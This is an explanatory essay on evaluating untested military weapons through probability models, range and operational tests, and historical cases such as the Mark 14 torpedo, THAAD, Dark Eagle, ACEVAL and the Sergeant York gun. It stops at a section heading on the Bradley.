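# How to evaluate military capability when systems have never been tested in combat

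## What is being estimated, and why peacetime evidence can mislead

Military capability is what a force or a weapon can achieve against a given opponent under given conditions. Governments have to estimate it long before fighting starts. They choose between aircraft that will not fly for a decade, decide how many missiles to stock, and judge whether a threat or an attack would succeed, often with equipment untested in combat and troops who have never fought. Their evidence comes from firing ranges, trials with soldiers, computer models, wargames, exercises and the record of earlier wars. Forecasts built on such evidence can fail badly. In 2022, most experts expected Russia to overwhelm the Ukrainian military quickly, according to World Politics Review's *Predicting Military Performance Can't Be Perfect. But It Can Be Better*.

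Part of the trouble is that "does it work?" can mean three things. It can mean that the weapon does what its designers intended, such as flying the required distance, hitting the target and exploding. It can mean that a force can use the weapon well, which takes trained crews, sensible tactics, spare parts and someone to find the targets. Or it can mean that the weapon changes the result of a battle or a war.

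Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. In the Franco-Prussian War, according to The Diplomat's *How Do You Measure a Revolution in Military Affairs?*, the French army had plenty of volley guns, forerunners of the machine gun, but used them as artillery because they looked like it. As a result, the guns could rarely hit their targets and were exposed to Prussian shelling. Fisher, who compares the British Bren and German MG42 machine guns of the Second World War, argues that a comparison of equipment is flawed if it leaves out training, doctrine, organisation and logistics. Problems at a lower level can also undermine a higher one. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping was a sound plan, and the encyclopedia article *Combat Effectiveness* notes that faulty torpedoes and timid crews could have ruined it, though they did not.

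The effect on the outcome is usually the hardest of the three to quantify. The US Army wanted to replace its Bradley infantry vehicle, which carries seven soldiers, with one that would carry a full squad of nine. The extra seats were easy to count, but there was no reliable data on how two more soldiers would affect the outcome of a fight. Partly for that reason, simulations by the Army and by the Congressional Budget Office favoured different vehicles (Cady, 2018, *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*).

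### Capability, readiness and effectiveness

Terminology guidance from the US Department of Defense describes capability as the ability to complete a task under specified conditions and to a specified level of performance. The claim "this missile can sink a destroyer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which destroyer, at what range, in what weather and with which defences switched on.

The Pentagon defines readiness as the ability of forces to fight and meet the demands of their assigned missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). People also use the word to cover almost every aspect of the military, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* says has clouded the American debate. In routine military reporting, it means something much narrower, a count of a unit's people, equipment and training against a standard. Discussions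 at the Pentagon eventually come to three questions posed by the political scientist Richard Betts: ready for what, ready with what, and ready when?

Effectiveness is what a force or weapon actually accomplishes against an opponent. *Strategic Readiness Core Dimensions* (2023), a draft memo from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, defines military effectiveness relative to a competitor's forces and notes that operational readiness involves no explicit judgement about effectiveness.

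Marine Corps University's *Ready or Not* describes two deployments by its author, a former Marine officer who later ran readiness reporting. In 1991 he was second in command of a reserve light armoured company entering Kuwait. The company had been short of officers, had little time to train together, and carried old radios duct-taped into racks made for newer ones. Its readiness was low on paper, but it accomplished its missions. In 2008 he served in Iraq with a cohesive, well-equipped team that was highly ready by any measure and completed its deployment successfully. Six years later, Islamic State overran the area and the Iraqi troops the team had worked with. These are anecdotes, as he says, but they show that readiness ratings can be only loosely related to performance, and performance to the eventual result.

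Auditors found the same looseness in the official figures. *Measures of Military Capability* (1985), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found many indicators for particular elements of capability but none for the whole. A later GAO review, *Measuring Military Capability*, found that unit status reports did not measure whether units could accomplish combat missions and were not necessarily comparable between units or over time. The Congressional Budget Office divided capability into force structure (the size of the forces), modernization (the quality of equipment), readiness for immediate combat, and sustainability (the materials needed to keep fighting), and warned that none of its measures captured capability directly.

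### A chain of probabilities

For a single weapon the usual measure is kill probability: the chance that one shot destroys or disables its target, under stated conditions. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, builds it from two parts. A damage function gives the chance of a kill at each miss distance, and the kill probability is the average of that function over all the distances by which shots are likely to miss. In the simplest case the weapon kills everything within a radius R and nothing beyond it, while the errors scatter evenly around the target with standard deviation σ in each direction. Then

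P = 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

The kill probability is 0.39 when R equals σ, and it falls to 0.12 if the scatter, σ, doubles while R stays the same. The calculation assumes that every shot either kills or fails completely. Washburn calls this assumption often unrealistic but practically universal.

An estimate must also cover the steps before the shot, because someone first needs a working missile and a target. The following figures are invented. Each gives the chance that a step succeeds if every earlier step has succeeded.

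| Step | Chance of success | Measured in a simple range test? |
|---|---|---|
| The missile is available and working | 0.9 | No |
| The force detects the target | 0.8 | No |
| The missile launches and flies reliably | 0.9 | Yes |
| It survives countermeasures | 0.7 | No |
| It hits | 0.8 | Yes |
| The hit destroys the target | 0.8 | No |

The product of the six numbers is about 0.29. A range test that measures only reliability and hits gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A kill probability counted from the moment of launch gives about 0.40. All three figures are correct, so a reader who sees one of them in a brochure or a budget request has to find out which it is. Suppose the opponent improves its countermeasures (anything it does to reduce the weapon's effect, such as jamming or decoys), and the chance of surviving them falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The total drops to about 0.08, but the range test still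 gives 0.72.

Analysts call such a sequence a kill chain. Rice (2022), in *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics*, writes the probability of completing it as a product of conditional probabilities, then adds that all the steps must fit within a single time window. In his example, finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging take 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes on average, or nine minutes in all. Yet the force needs a window of more than twelve minutes for an 80 per cent chance of finishing, because some steps will run long. Shortening the slowest step helps most when the window is generous, but shortening the fastest step helps more when it is tight, a result Rice finds somewhat counterintuitive.

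Firing more missiles helps less when a single cause can make them all fail. If shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one kills is one minus the product of their chances of failure, so four of the invented missiles at 0.29 each would destroy the target about 75 per cent of the time. But Washburn shows that an error common to all the shots, such as a wrong target location, breaks the assumption of independence. Jamming can do the same. Suppose the 0.7 in the table means that jamming defeats no missiles on seven days out of ten and every missile on the other three. If the remaining steps still vary independently, four missiles destroy the target about 62 per cent of the time, and no number of missiles can raise that figure above 70 per cent. An average taken from single shots on different days would not reveal this kind of common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition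 makes many shots fail together.

### Four gaps between peacetime and war

Testers choose the terrain, weather and targets, and can try only a few combinations. Cady notes that cost and time prevent an operational test from covering them all. The weapon's design may also assume a typical case. Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance*, observe that conventional missile guidance minimises miss distance and so implicitly sets the smallest adequate warhead for the expected target. Against a different target or in a different engagement, that warhead may be too small and the kill probability may drop sharply. Even a favourable test can leave the effects of such conditions unknown. The Pentagon's operational test office approved of a guided artillery shell in DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* (2014), but also asked the Army to collect data on how terrain, vegetation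 and body armour altered the shell's lethality.

People behave differently when they are in danger, and sometimes when they only imagine it. In British range trials of the PIAT, a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon of the Second World War, soldiers scored a noticeably higher percentage of hits on tanks that were crossing or driving away than on tanks coming towards them, although none of the tanks put them in danger. *Small Arms, Small Data*, which reanalysed the trials, reports that the firers put this down to a "sense of hurry". It found that the target's direction mattered, while its range had no substantial effect on the scatter of the shots. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the difficulties that make simple things hard in war, and doubted that anyone without personal experience of war could see where they lay. The only remedy he offered was for an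 army to become used to war, which it cannot do in peacetime.

The opponent adapts, too. In the 2014 tests, the Excalibur shell achieved 97 per cent reliability and met its accuracy requirement of 10 metres with and without jamming of the satellite signals that guide it. Ukrainian gunners also had good results with it at first. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post put its hit rate at over 50 per cent in early 2023 and below 10 per cent some months later, and attributed the drop to Russian jamming. The later figure is uncertain because the gunners were firing far fewer shells by then and observers did not see many of them land. However, the same assessments report that the hit rate of the JDAM, a guided bomb, also fell within weeks of its first use. The Americans supplied a more resistant version, and the Russians increased their countermeasures again. Testers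 can include only the jamming that they think of and can reproduce, while an enemy with months to study a weapon can do something else.

Finally, those who produce the evidence usually have an interest in the result. Manufacturers want sales, programme offices want to keep their programmes, and commanders want to look competent. Cardinal Richelieu, who set up what may have been the first regular readiness reports in the 1630s, is said to have complained that he got more accurate information about his own army from captured enemy documents than from his commanders. In April 2026 Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that his agency had supplied "battle-proven" systems that had saved thousands of lives in the past year. He may be right, but the agency developed those systems and depends on Congress for its money. Interests also affect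 claims about combat performance, as the long dispute over how many Iraqi missiles the Patriot stopped in 1991 illustrates. Some people have an interest in reporting bad news. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the failing shells with The Washington Post, for example, hoped to draw attention to their army's needs. Secrecy makes these biases harder to correct, because outsiders seldom see the data behind a claim.

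### Errors in both directions

Peacetime estimates are not always too high, so simply marking them down would be a mistake. Capability depends on the opponent, which also has unreliable equipment, frightened crews and optimistic reports. A service that wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. Some weapons also perform well in combat. Nearly 90 per cent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets despite the jamming, according to the assessments The Washington Post obtained. Peacetime measures can also miss a weapon's most important use. The Diplomat notes that the treaties naval powers signed after the First World War limited aircraft carriers' tonnage and guns but not their aircraft, which proved far more important in the next war.

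Overestimating one's own forces, or underestimating the enemy's, leads to wars that should not have started and to munitions shortages. In the case of the invented missile, a planner who wants to destroy a hundred targets and trusts the test-range figure of 0.72 will buy about 140 missiles. At 0.29, the planner would need about 345 on average, and about 1,200 after the opponent improves its countermeasures.

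The opposite error is less visible, because nobody holds an inquiry into a war that a government avoided because it wrongly expected to lose. Suppose the planner expects the strong countermeasures and buys 1,200 missiles, but the countermeasures turn out not to work at all. The true figure is about 0.41, so roughly four-fifths of the purchase was unnecessary and the money could have been spent on something else. The government may also have abandoned an ally or accepted bad terms that it could have refused. The Diplomat gives the example of China's anti-ship ballistic missiles, which had never been used in combat at the time of writing. If they kept American forces from helping Taiwan, they would have succeeded without being fired. Governments can hardly insure against every such error. *Ready or Not* argues that only a clear superiority in both numbers and quality drives the risk down, and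 that no country short of full mobilisation can afford this everywhere at once.

### The kinds of evidence

A range test is an instrumented trial of a weapon under controlled conditions, usually run by its developers. In an operational test, ordinary crews use production equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat. Mathematical models and computer simulations calculate the outcome of fighting from assumptions about weapons, forces and terrain. In a wargame, human players make the decisions that shape the course of a simulated conflict. An exercise sends real units into the field for non-lethal combat against a simulated or live opponent. Past wars provide the only evidence from actual combat, but they involved other weapons and other armies. Experts use their judgement to fill gaps in this evidence, often by estimating quantities that nobody has measured.

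Cady compared four sources of data for combat simulations (past combat, operational tests, other simulations and expert judgement) by their quantity, detail and realism, and found none sufficient alone. Past combat is the most realistic, but the records are sparse and rarely show who fired at what from which distance. Operational tests yield better measurements, but only in a handful of situations. A simulation can run hundreds of times, but its output is only as good as its input data, some of which may come from the other three sources. All four are checked through validation, which the military historian Trevor Dupuy, in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), defined for models as confirming that the output is consistent with the real process the model is meant to represent. For a weapon that has never been in combat, the part of that process that can be measured most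 directly is the weapon's flight.

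## Range tests of the weapon itself

A range test starts from a question that one flight can answer, such as whether an interceptor can hit a missile launched from a given distance. Before the flight, the developers fix the conditions, define success and simulate the engagement so that they have a prediction to compare with the result. In a strike missile, they usually replace the explosive with instruments that radio back the missile's position, temperatures and steering commands. External radars and cameras also track the missile. Engineers then reconstruct the flight second by second to find the cause of any miss, because a bad sensor and a sticking valve can produce the same one.

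The Missile Defense Agency tested THAAD, an American system that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them late in their flight, at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific on 30 August 2019. THAAD's radar tracked a medium-range target, and an interceptor from a launcher far from the rest of the battery destroyed the target, according to Shephard Media's *THAAD carries out missile intercept test*.

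Testers mostly measure damage in separate tests. In an arena test, they set off a warhead inside a ring of panels and record the blast and fragments. In a sled test, a rocket sled drives the warhead into a target. The Navy needs six sled tests of its Naval Strike Missile to check that the warhead survives hitting a ship and explodes inside it. It planned one for 2026 and was still seeking money for the other five, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

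Test series are this short mainly because of their cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that hypersonic missiles like the Army's Dark Eagle would cost about $41 million each if 300 were bought. A missile-defence test also uses up a target, which is itself a missile, and ties up scarce instrumented ships. Some tests fail to produce the required data, as happened in July 2024 when the Navy attempted a shot to help measure the lethality of its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

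### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a weapon works with probability p on every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/n),

the 95 per cent lower bound on reliability. If the true reliability were any lower, a perfect run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is a floor and not a best guess, since the weapon may be much better than its short record can show.

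| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.83 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a missile is at least 90 per cent reliable takes 29 trials if none fail, or 46 if one does. At $41 million a missile, 29 shots would cost about $1.2 billion. Showing 99 per cent reliability would take 299 trials without a failure, which would use up all but one of the 300 missiles.

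THAAD had made 11 intercepts in 11 tests by about 2014. Lockheed Martin's *THAAD Media Kit* now gives the record as 17 for 17, but only 16 of those intercepts used a THAAD interceptor. In the other, in March 2022, THAAD controlled two Patriot interceptors fired at one target, according to the Missile Defense Agency. Counting only the 16, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the THAAD interceptor's success rate has risen from 0.76 to 0.83 since about 2014. DOT&E's list of missile-defence tests for fiscal year 2025 includes a ground test of THAAD but no THAAD intercept.

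THAAD's current streak of successes began in 2006. Between 1995 and 1999, an earlier version of the interceptor missed six times in a row before hitting twice. Leaving those shots out is reasonable, because the developers redesigned the missile. But they have kept changing the system since 2006, so by the same reasoning the oldest successes in the streak are weaker evidence about the version soldiers operate today.

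Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* has a separate column for tests in which the target failed. Because the interceptor had nothing to hit, counting these tests separately is fair, provided the testers set the rule before the flight.

### When shots fail together

Firing twice is the usual remedy for an unreliable weapon, but it does not help when jamming stops every missile or when the weapon cannot defeat that type of target. If each shot independently has a 0.8 chance of success, two shots have a 0.96 chance of at least one success. If instead there are five equally common types of target, and the weapon always defeats four of them and never the fifth, the chance of success stays at 0.8 however many shots are fired.

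Such a common-cause failure also undermines the table above, which assumes that each trial is an independent sample of wartime conditions. If the developers had tested this weapon against only one of the five types, they would have had four chances in five of a perfect record, however many shots they fired. THAAD's makers advertise it for use against short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In the extreme case where the result depended only on the target's range class, sixteen successes would count as only three independent successes, and the floor would be 0.37. The real floor is presumably well above that, but nobody can calculate it from the number of intercepts alone. DOT&E reports that American missile-defence tests have covered too few realistic countermeasures and attack sizes, and that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flights to demonstrate one new capability.

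By December 2021, the interceptors that protect the United States itself had hit their targets in 12 of 19 attempts, according to the Missile Defense Agency. At that rate, four shots would destroy a warhead about 98 per cent of the time if each shot's chance of failure were independent of the others. But investigators traced a miss in December 2010 to vibration that upset the guidance unit of the newest model, and the agency had already put other interceptors of that model in silos. Firing three more of the same model might have added very little protection, because they could have failed for the same reason.

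### The Mark 14 torpedo

The faulty torpedoes that hampered American submarines in the war against Japan had been through years of trials. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the Mark 14 in the 1930s with a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel. Each torpedo cost about $10,000 and the Navy wanted it back, so crews fired it with a water-filled practice head, in runs that measured speed, course and depth. Before the war, the Navy tested the exploder live against a vessel only once, in 1926, when a prototype failed on the first of two shots at an old submarine. It did not fire a live Mark 14 at a ship in those years.

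Once the war began, captains reported torpedoes that passed under their targets, blew up early or hit without exploding. The Navy's ordnance bureau tended to blame the captains. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia, and the holes showed that they ran about eleven feet deeper than set. They ran deep because the real warheads were heavier than the practice heads, and because water flowing past the depth sensor distorted its reading. Newport had missed this because its test recorder had a similar error, so its readings matched the torpedo's.

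The magnetic exploder still misfired after the depth was corrected, partly because a ship's magnetic field varies around the world. Admiral Nimitz had his submarines switch it off in June 1943. They then relied on the contact exploder, but a month later the submarine *Tinosa* repeatedly hit a stationary Japanese ship square on without an explosion. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and recovered a dud, then dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten failed when they landed flat, and far fewer failed when they struck at an angle. The impact was jamming the firing pin, and lighter pins fixed the fault by the autumn, nearly two years into the war.

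A few trials would have been enough to reveal the fault. With a failure rate of 70 per cent, three live shots fired square on at a steel hull have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one dud. Small samples are weak evidence that a weapon is very reliable, but they usually reveal a gross fault if the tests include the step that fails.

### From the test range to the wartime trajectory

Long-range nuclear missiles are harder to evaluate because nobody can rehearse their wartime flights. The US Air Force regularly takes a Minuteman missile from its silo, moves it to California, replaces the nuclear warhead with a test payload and fires it at Kwajalein. In a nuclear war the missile would leave from the northern plains and fly over the Arctic.

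The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed many of the people who built missile guidance, examined this gap in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He argued that a test establishes a fact about one specially prepared missile on one route. Anyone who uses that result to predict wartime accuracy must judge that test and use are similar in every respect that matters, and further tests on the same range cannot establish that similarity. In the early 1980s, critics of American missile policy, including the engineer J. Edward Anderson, argued that uncharted variations in gravity and other forces along the polar route might push every warhead off target in the same direction.

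In the simple model from Washburn's notes, a warhead with a lethal radius of 2σ, where σ measures the scatter of the shots, has a kill probability of 0.86. Such a bias, if it shifted every shot by a further 2σ, would reduce that probability to 0.40. Test flights would not reveal the bias, because it would appear only on the other route.

Guidance engineers replied that they rely on more than extrapolation from Kwajalein. They divide the expected miss into contributions from gyroscopes, accelerometers, the gravity map and re-entry, and check each one separately. Satellites and surveys measure gravity along the polar route. Submarines fire their missiles from other places in other directions, and the same equations predict where those land. On this view, a large bias that appeared only over the Arctic would need a cause that none of these measurements had detected.

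MacKenzie answered that each check involves its own judgement of similarity. He also described a "certainty trough": the people who build guidance systems doubt them more than the officers and officials who rely on them, and hostile outsiders doubt them most. His argument shows that wartime accuracy is an inference, but not that the inference is wrong. The engineers have the better case on gravity, since they can measure it without launching anything. They have less evidence about how hundreds of missiles would perform if crews launched them together from silos under attack.

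### Nuclear warheads without explosive tests

The United States has tested a submarine's nuclear missile from launch to nuclear explosion only once, in May 1962. One success in one trial gives a lower bound of 0.05 on reliability, at 95% confidence. A few years later, engineers found that a safety device in that missile's warheads could jam, and by some estimates three-quarters of one version of the warhead would not have worked.

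The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories now take apart a few warheads of each type every year to look for corrosion, cracks and worn components. They fly missiles carrying dummy warheads to test the fuzes and electronics. They compress plutonium with high explosive in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use giant lasers in California to reach some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion. They combine these results using supercomputer models checked against data from the old explosions.

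The laboratories then compare a margin with its uncertainty. The first stage of a warhead, for example, has to release enough energy to ignite the second. If calculations put that energy 20 units above the minimum and could be wrong by 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Ageing can reduce the margin, and better experiments can reduce the uncertainty. As the ratio approaches 1, the laboratories have to change the warhead or learn more about it. Their directors report to the government every year on whether the stockpile needs an explosive test.

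Supporters say that the laboratories understand their warheads better now than when they could explode them. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most types would last at least a century, and in 2009 that refurbishment could extend the life of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. Doubters answer that refurbishment adds small changes that move the warhead further from the design tested in Nevada. The designers who ran those tests have retired, and the models could share an error nobody has thought to look for. In 2019 JASON urged the government to resume making plutonium cores quickly, as a hedge against ageing.

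If nuclear explosive testing resumed, five successful explosions would show with 95 percent confidence only that one type of warhead is at least 0.55 reliable. The tests would be more useful for checking the physics in the models, which becomes more pressing the further new warheads depart from tested ones. The case for lasting confidence looks stronger for existing designs that change little. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

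### Dark Eagle

A weapon can also pass flight tests before anyone has measured what it does to a target. The Army's Dark Eagle, a rocket that releases an unpowered glider at more than five times the speed of sound, made its first successful flight from the Army's own launcher in December 2024. Soon afterwards, TWZ's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* reported that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, could not adequately determine the missile's lethality.

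DOT&E had still reached no finding in March 2026. The first sled and flight tests had not used realistic targets, so they provided no direct evidence of the damage the weapon would do. During 2025 the Navy measured how air resistance slows the warhead's fragments, held another arena test and tried firing the warhead from a large gun. DOT&E had not yet received the arena test data. If the gun method works, the Navy can test high-speed impacts for much less than the price of a flight test. DOT&E warned that, until the Navy knows how lethal the missile is, planners may assign too many missiles to a target or fail to achieve the intended effect. A battery has eight missiles, so it can attack only four targets if each needs two.

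The Army and Navy launched the missile successfully again on 26 March 2026, according to the Department of War's *Army and Navy Continue Tests of Hypersonic Missile* (2026). By then Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programmes, was predicting that the first battery would be fully equipped within weeks. Bloomberg's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) contrasted his forecast with Pentagon assessments that more testing was needed first. On 30 November Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted him as saying that it was "fully fielded", which means that soldiers have the equipment. But DOT&E did not expect enough data for a full evaluation until operational tests end in early 2027.

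### What failed tests teach

Dark Eagle reached its troops about three years late because of problems in testing. In 2023 the Army called off three planned launches, and it blamed the launcher for much of the delay. *US Army’s Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year’s end* (Judson, 2023) quotes Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, as saying of the problems, "It's actually good we're finding these." Information theory supports his point, though an official with a late programme would be expected to make it anyway. The less probable an outcome was beforehand, the more information it gives, measured in bits. If engineers are 95 per cent sure that a test will succeed, a success yields 0.07 bits and a failure 4.3. On average, the test yields about 0.29 bits, compared with a full bit for a test as uncertain as a coin toss. Engineers who want to learn more should therefore choose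 harder tests, but the need to protect a perfect record gives a programme reason to choose easy ones.

However, the measure counts only how surprising a result is, and engineers still have to find the cause. A new version of the Javelin anti-tank missile failed a flight test in fiscal year 2022, and DOT&E reported in 2026 that the analysis was still under way. An early fault can also prevent engineers from testing later stages of the flight. For example, a launch that the Army calls off yields no data on the glider. THAAD's six misses in the 1990s came largely from defects in separate components. In 1998 a panel led by the retired general Larry Welch concluded that missile-defence programmes were in a "rush to failure", flying hardware before they had tested it properly on the ground. Engineers may learn as much about such faults from a ground test with a crane and a steel plate as from a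 flight, at a small fraction of the price.

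## Operational tests with ordinary crews and a live opponent

In an operational test, ordinary crews have to use the weapon to carry out a mission against an opposing force (a unit that plays the enemy), whereas in a range test people who know the weapon well usually operate it against a target that follows a plan.

*Operational Testing*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, collects Pentagon rules for these tests. A manufacturer's staff may take part only in work that they would also do in a war, and the manufacturer may not help set the criteria for judging the results. The test equipment must have the same parts and software as the first production batch. For major programmes, DOT&E must approve the plan in writing before the test starts, and a computer model cannot replace the trials. DOT&E then reports to Congress before the programme can go beyond low-rate production.

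### From test plan to verdict

Testers first choose the conditions. Suppose they want to know how darkness, jamming, a moving target and an inexperienced crew affect an anti-tank missile's performance. Each factor has two settings, which makes 16 combinations. If crews fire once in each, every factor splits the shots into eight against eight, so all 16 shots help to measure all four effects. Testers who changed one factor at a time from a standard case would need five set-ups. With 15 shots, or three per set-up, they could compare only three against three, and the uncertainty in each effect would be about 1.6 times as large. They would also miss effects that appear only when factors combine, such as new crews doing badly only at night. Statisticians call this method "design of experiments", and DOT&E advocates it as a way to get the most information from scarce resources.

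Small samples still limit what a test can show. Suppose the crews hit with six of eight shots by day and three of eight by night. If darkness made no difference, chance alone would give the day shots a lead that large about one time in six. Testers therefore prefer to record quantities such as miss distance or the time a crew takes to find the target, which provide more information than a hit or a miss.

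During the trials the opposing force manoeuvres, hides and attacks. Testers cannot fire live missiles at its crews, so they use lasers or computers to determine casualties, based on kill probabilities from other tests. The casualty count is therefore partly the output of a model. Testers must also decide beforehand what makes a trial valid and what counts as success.

The evaluators then judge whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. It is effective if its crews can accomplish the mission with it, and suitable if a unit can keep it working in the field with the available mechanics, training and spare parts. It is survivable if the equipment and the people in it can survive an attack. Part of the evidence for survivability comes from live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real munitions at the vehicle.

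### AIMVAL and ACEVAL

The rules of a mock battle can favour one side, which was the complaint about two air combat trials in Nevada in 1977. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) recounts their history. The US Air Force and Navy each wanted their own new short-range heat-seeking missile. In 1975 Congress cancelled both missiles and ordered a trial, AIMVAL, to find a common design. Pentagon officials added a second trial, ACEVAL, because they did not know whether one new F-15 or F-14 fighter was worth two, three or four Soviet MiG-21s.

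In both AIMVAL and ACEVAL, F-15s and F-14s fought F-5Es, small and cheap fighters that represented the Soviet side. The F-5Es carried a simulated missile of the kind planners expected the Soviets to have by 1985. AIMVAL lasted five months and compared five missile concepts in more than 1,000 trials and 2,600 sorties. ACEVAL ran 720 trials and 3,222 sorties between June and November, and mainly varied the starting positions and the number of aircraft on each side. The instruments could track up to eight aircraft, enough for four against four. When the computer predicted a kill, observers on the ground told the target's pilot that he was out.

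One of the main measures was the exchange ratio, the losses one side inflicts divided by the losses it suffers. An analyst summed up ACEVAL by saying that the ratio moved towards one as more fighters joined the engagement, which meant that nearly everyone died in a big enough fight. A few years later, a group of Pentagon critics known as the Reformers argued that the trials had shown the value of numbers. The Air Force could buy four F-5s for the price of one F-15.

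The services replied that the rules had kept the F-15 and F-14 from using most of what made them expensive. The instrumented range was only 30 miles across, so the organisers required F-15 and F-14 pilots to identify every target by sight before firing. Both aircraft had powerful radars and a medium-range missile that were meant to let them fire without getting that close. Some rules were compromises between the services. The Air Force and Navy could not agree on how vulnerable their own fighters were, so the computer treated both as if they were the older F-4. The Navy then announced that it would fit its F-14s with a television sight that let crews identify targets from further away, and the organisers allowed it over the Air Force's protests.

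A thread on a hobbyists' forum, *The (rigged?) ACEVAL/AIMEVAL air combat evaluations 1975 -1978*, repeats a stronger accusation by Navy participants. The thread gives the official exchange ratio as 2:1 in favour of the F-15 and F-14 side, but they claimed that this side had at one stage reached 6:1 and that the organisers changed the rules whenever it gained an advantage. The claim is second-hand and comes from people with a stake in the F-14. Fino describes almost the opposite failing, in which officials knew about flaws in the test's design but hesitated to correct them because Congress might accuse them of manipulating it.

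More sorties would not have settled the matter, because repetition reduces only random error and every sortie took place under the same identification rule. An Air Force general warned at the time that the number of trials made the results look more trustworthy than they were. Test officials later told Congress that they had examined perhaps "2 inches on the yardstick of air superiority". An unofficial analysis found that numbers and other quantifiable variables accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and that human factors mattered far more.

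In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition fighters shot down 33 Iraqi aircraft and lost one, according to CSBA, a Washington think tank. Sixteen of the 33 engagements took place beyond visual range. In 27 of the 33, a radar aircraft identified the target before the fighters detected it, at an average distance of over 70 nautical miles, more than twice the width of the Nevada range. Iraq's air force was heavily outnumbered and many of its pilots soon fled to Iran, so the war isn't a clean test of the F-15 either. But in the first three days, while the Iraqis were still trying to defend their airspace, coalition fighters shot down 11 aircraft for each one they lost.

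ACEVAL was a poor guide to how many F-15s to buy, the question it was meant to answer, though it was probably a fair guide to close-range fights in which both sides have missiles that can hit from any direction. The Air Force saw how deadly the F-5 could be at close range and sped up work on a longer-range missile so that its pilots could stay out of such fights. The pilots had also been free to invent tactics, and one thought the trials had advanced air combat tactics by at least five years.

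### Sergeant York

By the early 1980s many members of Congress doubted that the services could be trusted to test their own weapons. GAO (1983) testified in June that the Pentagon was short of aerial targets and simulators for enemy electronic warfare, and was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they actually performed. On the same day Senator William Roth, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), said that contractors and Pentagon officials both wanted to reach production fast. He saw many benefits in moving fast, provided that someone independent checked what the weapon could do.

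Congress created DOT&E that September. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the service buying the weapon. In *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), David Pryor, a senator who had helped write the law, compared the earlier arrangement to students grading their own exams.

The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was an early case for the new office. The Army wanted it quickly, to protect tanks from helicopters and attack aircraft. It had the contractor, Ford Aerospace, combine an existing radar, guns and tank chassis. It supervised the work lightly and postponed most operational testing until after production began. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) found that decision-makers had no critical information about the gun's performance in realistic conditions until its fourth year of production.

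In controlled tests that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 contract specifications. The operational test ended in June and included 51 valid 30-minute trials. The Army had decided to call the gun effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the Vulcan, the gun it was to replace.

The evaluators disagreed about the results. The Army's experimentation centre thought that 51 trials were too few under such varied conditions, so it gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft within them, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. Those opportunities were not independent trials, because the ones in a single battle shared the same crews, ground and weather. The Army's operational test agency used the trials but dropped those in which the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the standard. Army headquarters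 called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. DOT&E reviewed the same data and called it a marginal improvement that did not adequately protect the force, because helicopters could attack from beyond its range. The Pentagon told GAO that the Army's final assessment had used additional and more valid results.

Part of this disagreement was over whether to judge the gun against its predecessor or by how well it protected the troops, since a better gun could still leave them exposed. The evidence on suitability was clearer. The Army required the gun to be available 90 per cent of the time, but in the test it was available no more than 64 per cent of the time. The test agency estimated 33 per cent once it counted waits for parts and administrative delays, which would have left four guns in a group of twelve ready to fight.

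Time (1985) reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns. The Army's warranty covered only the contract's specifications, and Ford Aerospace had never promised that the gun would work in battle.

### The Bradley and live-fire testing

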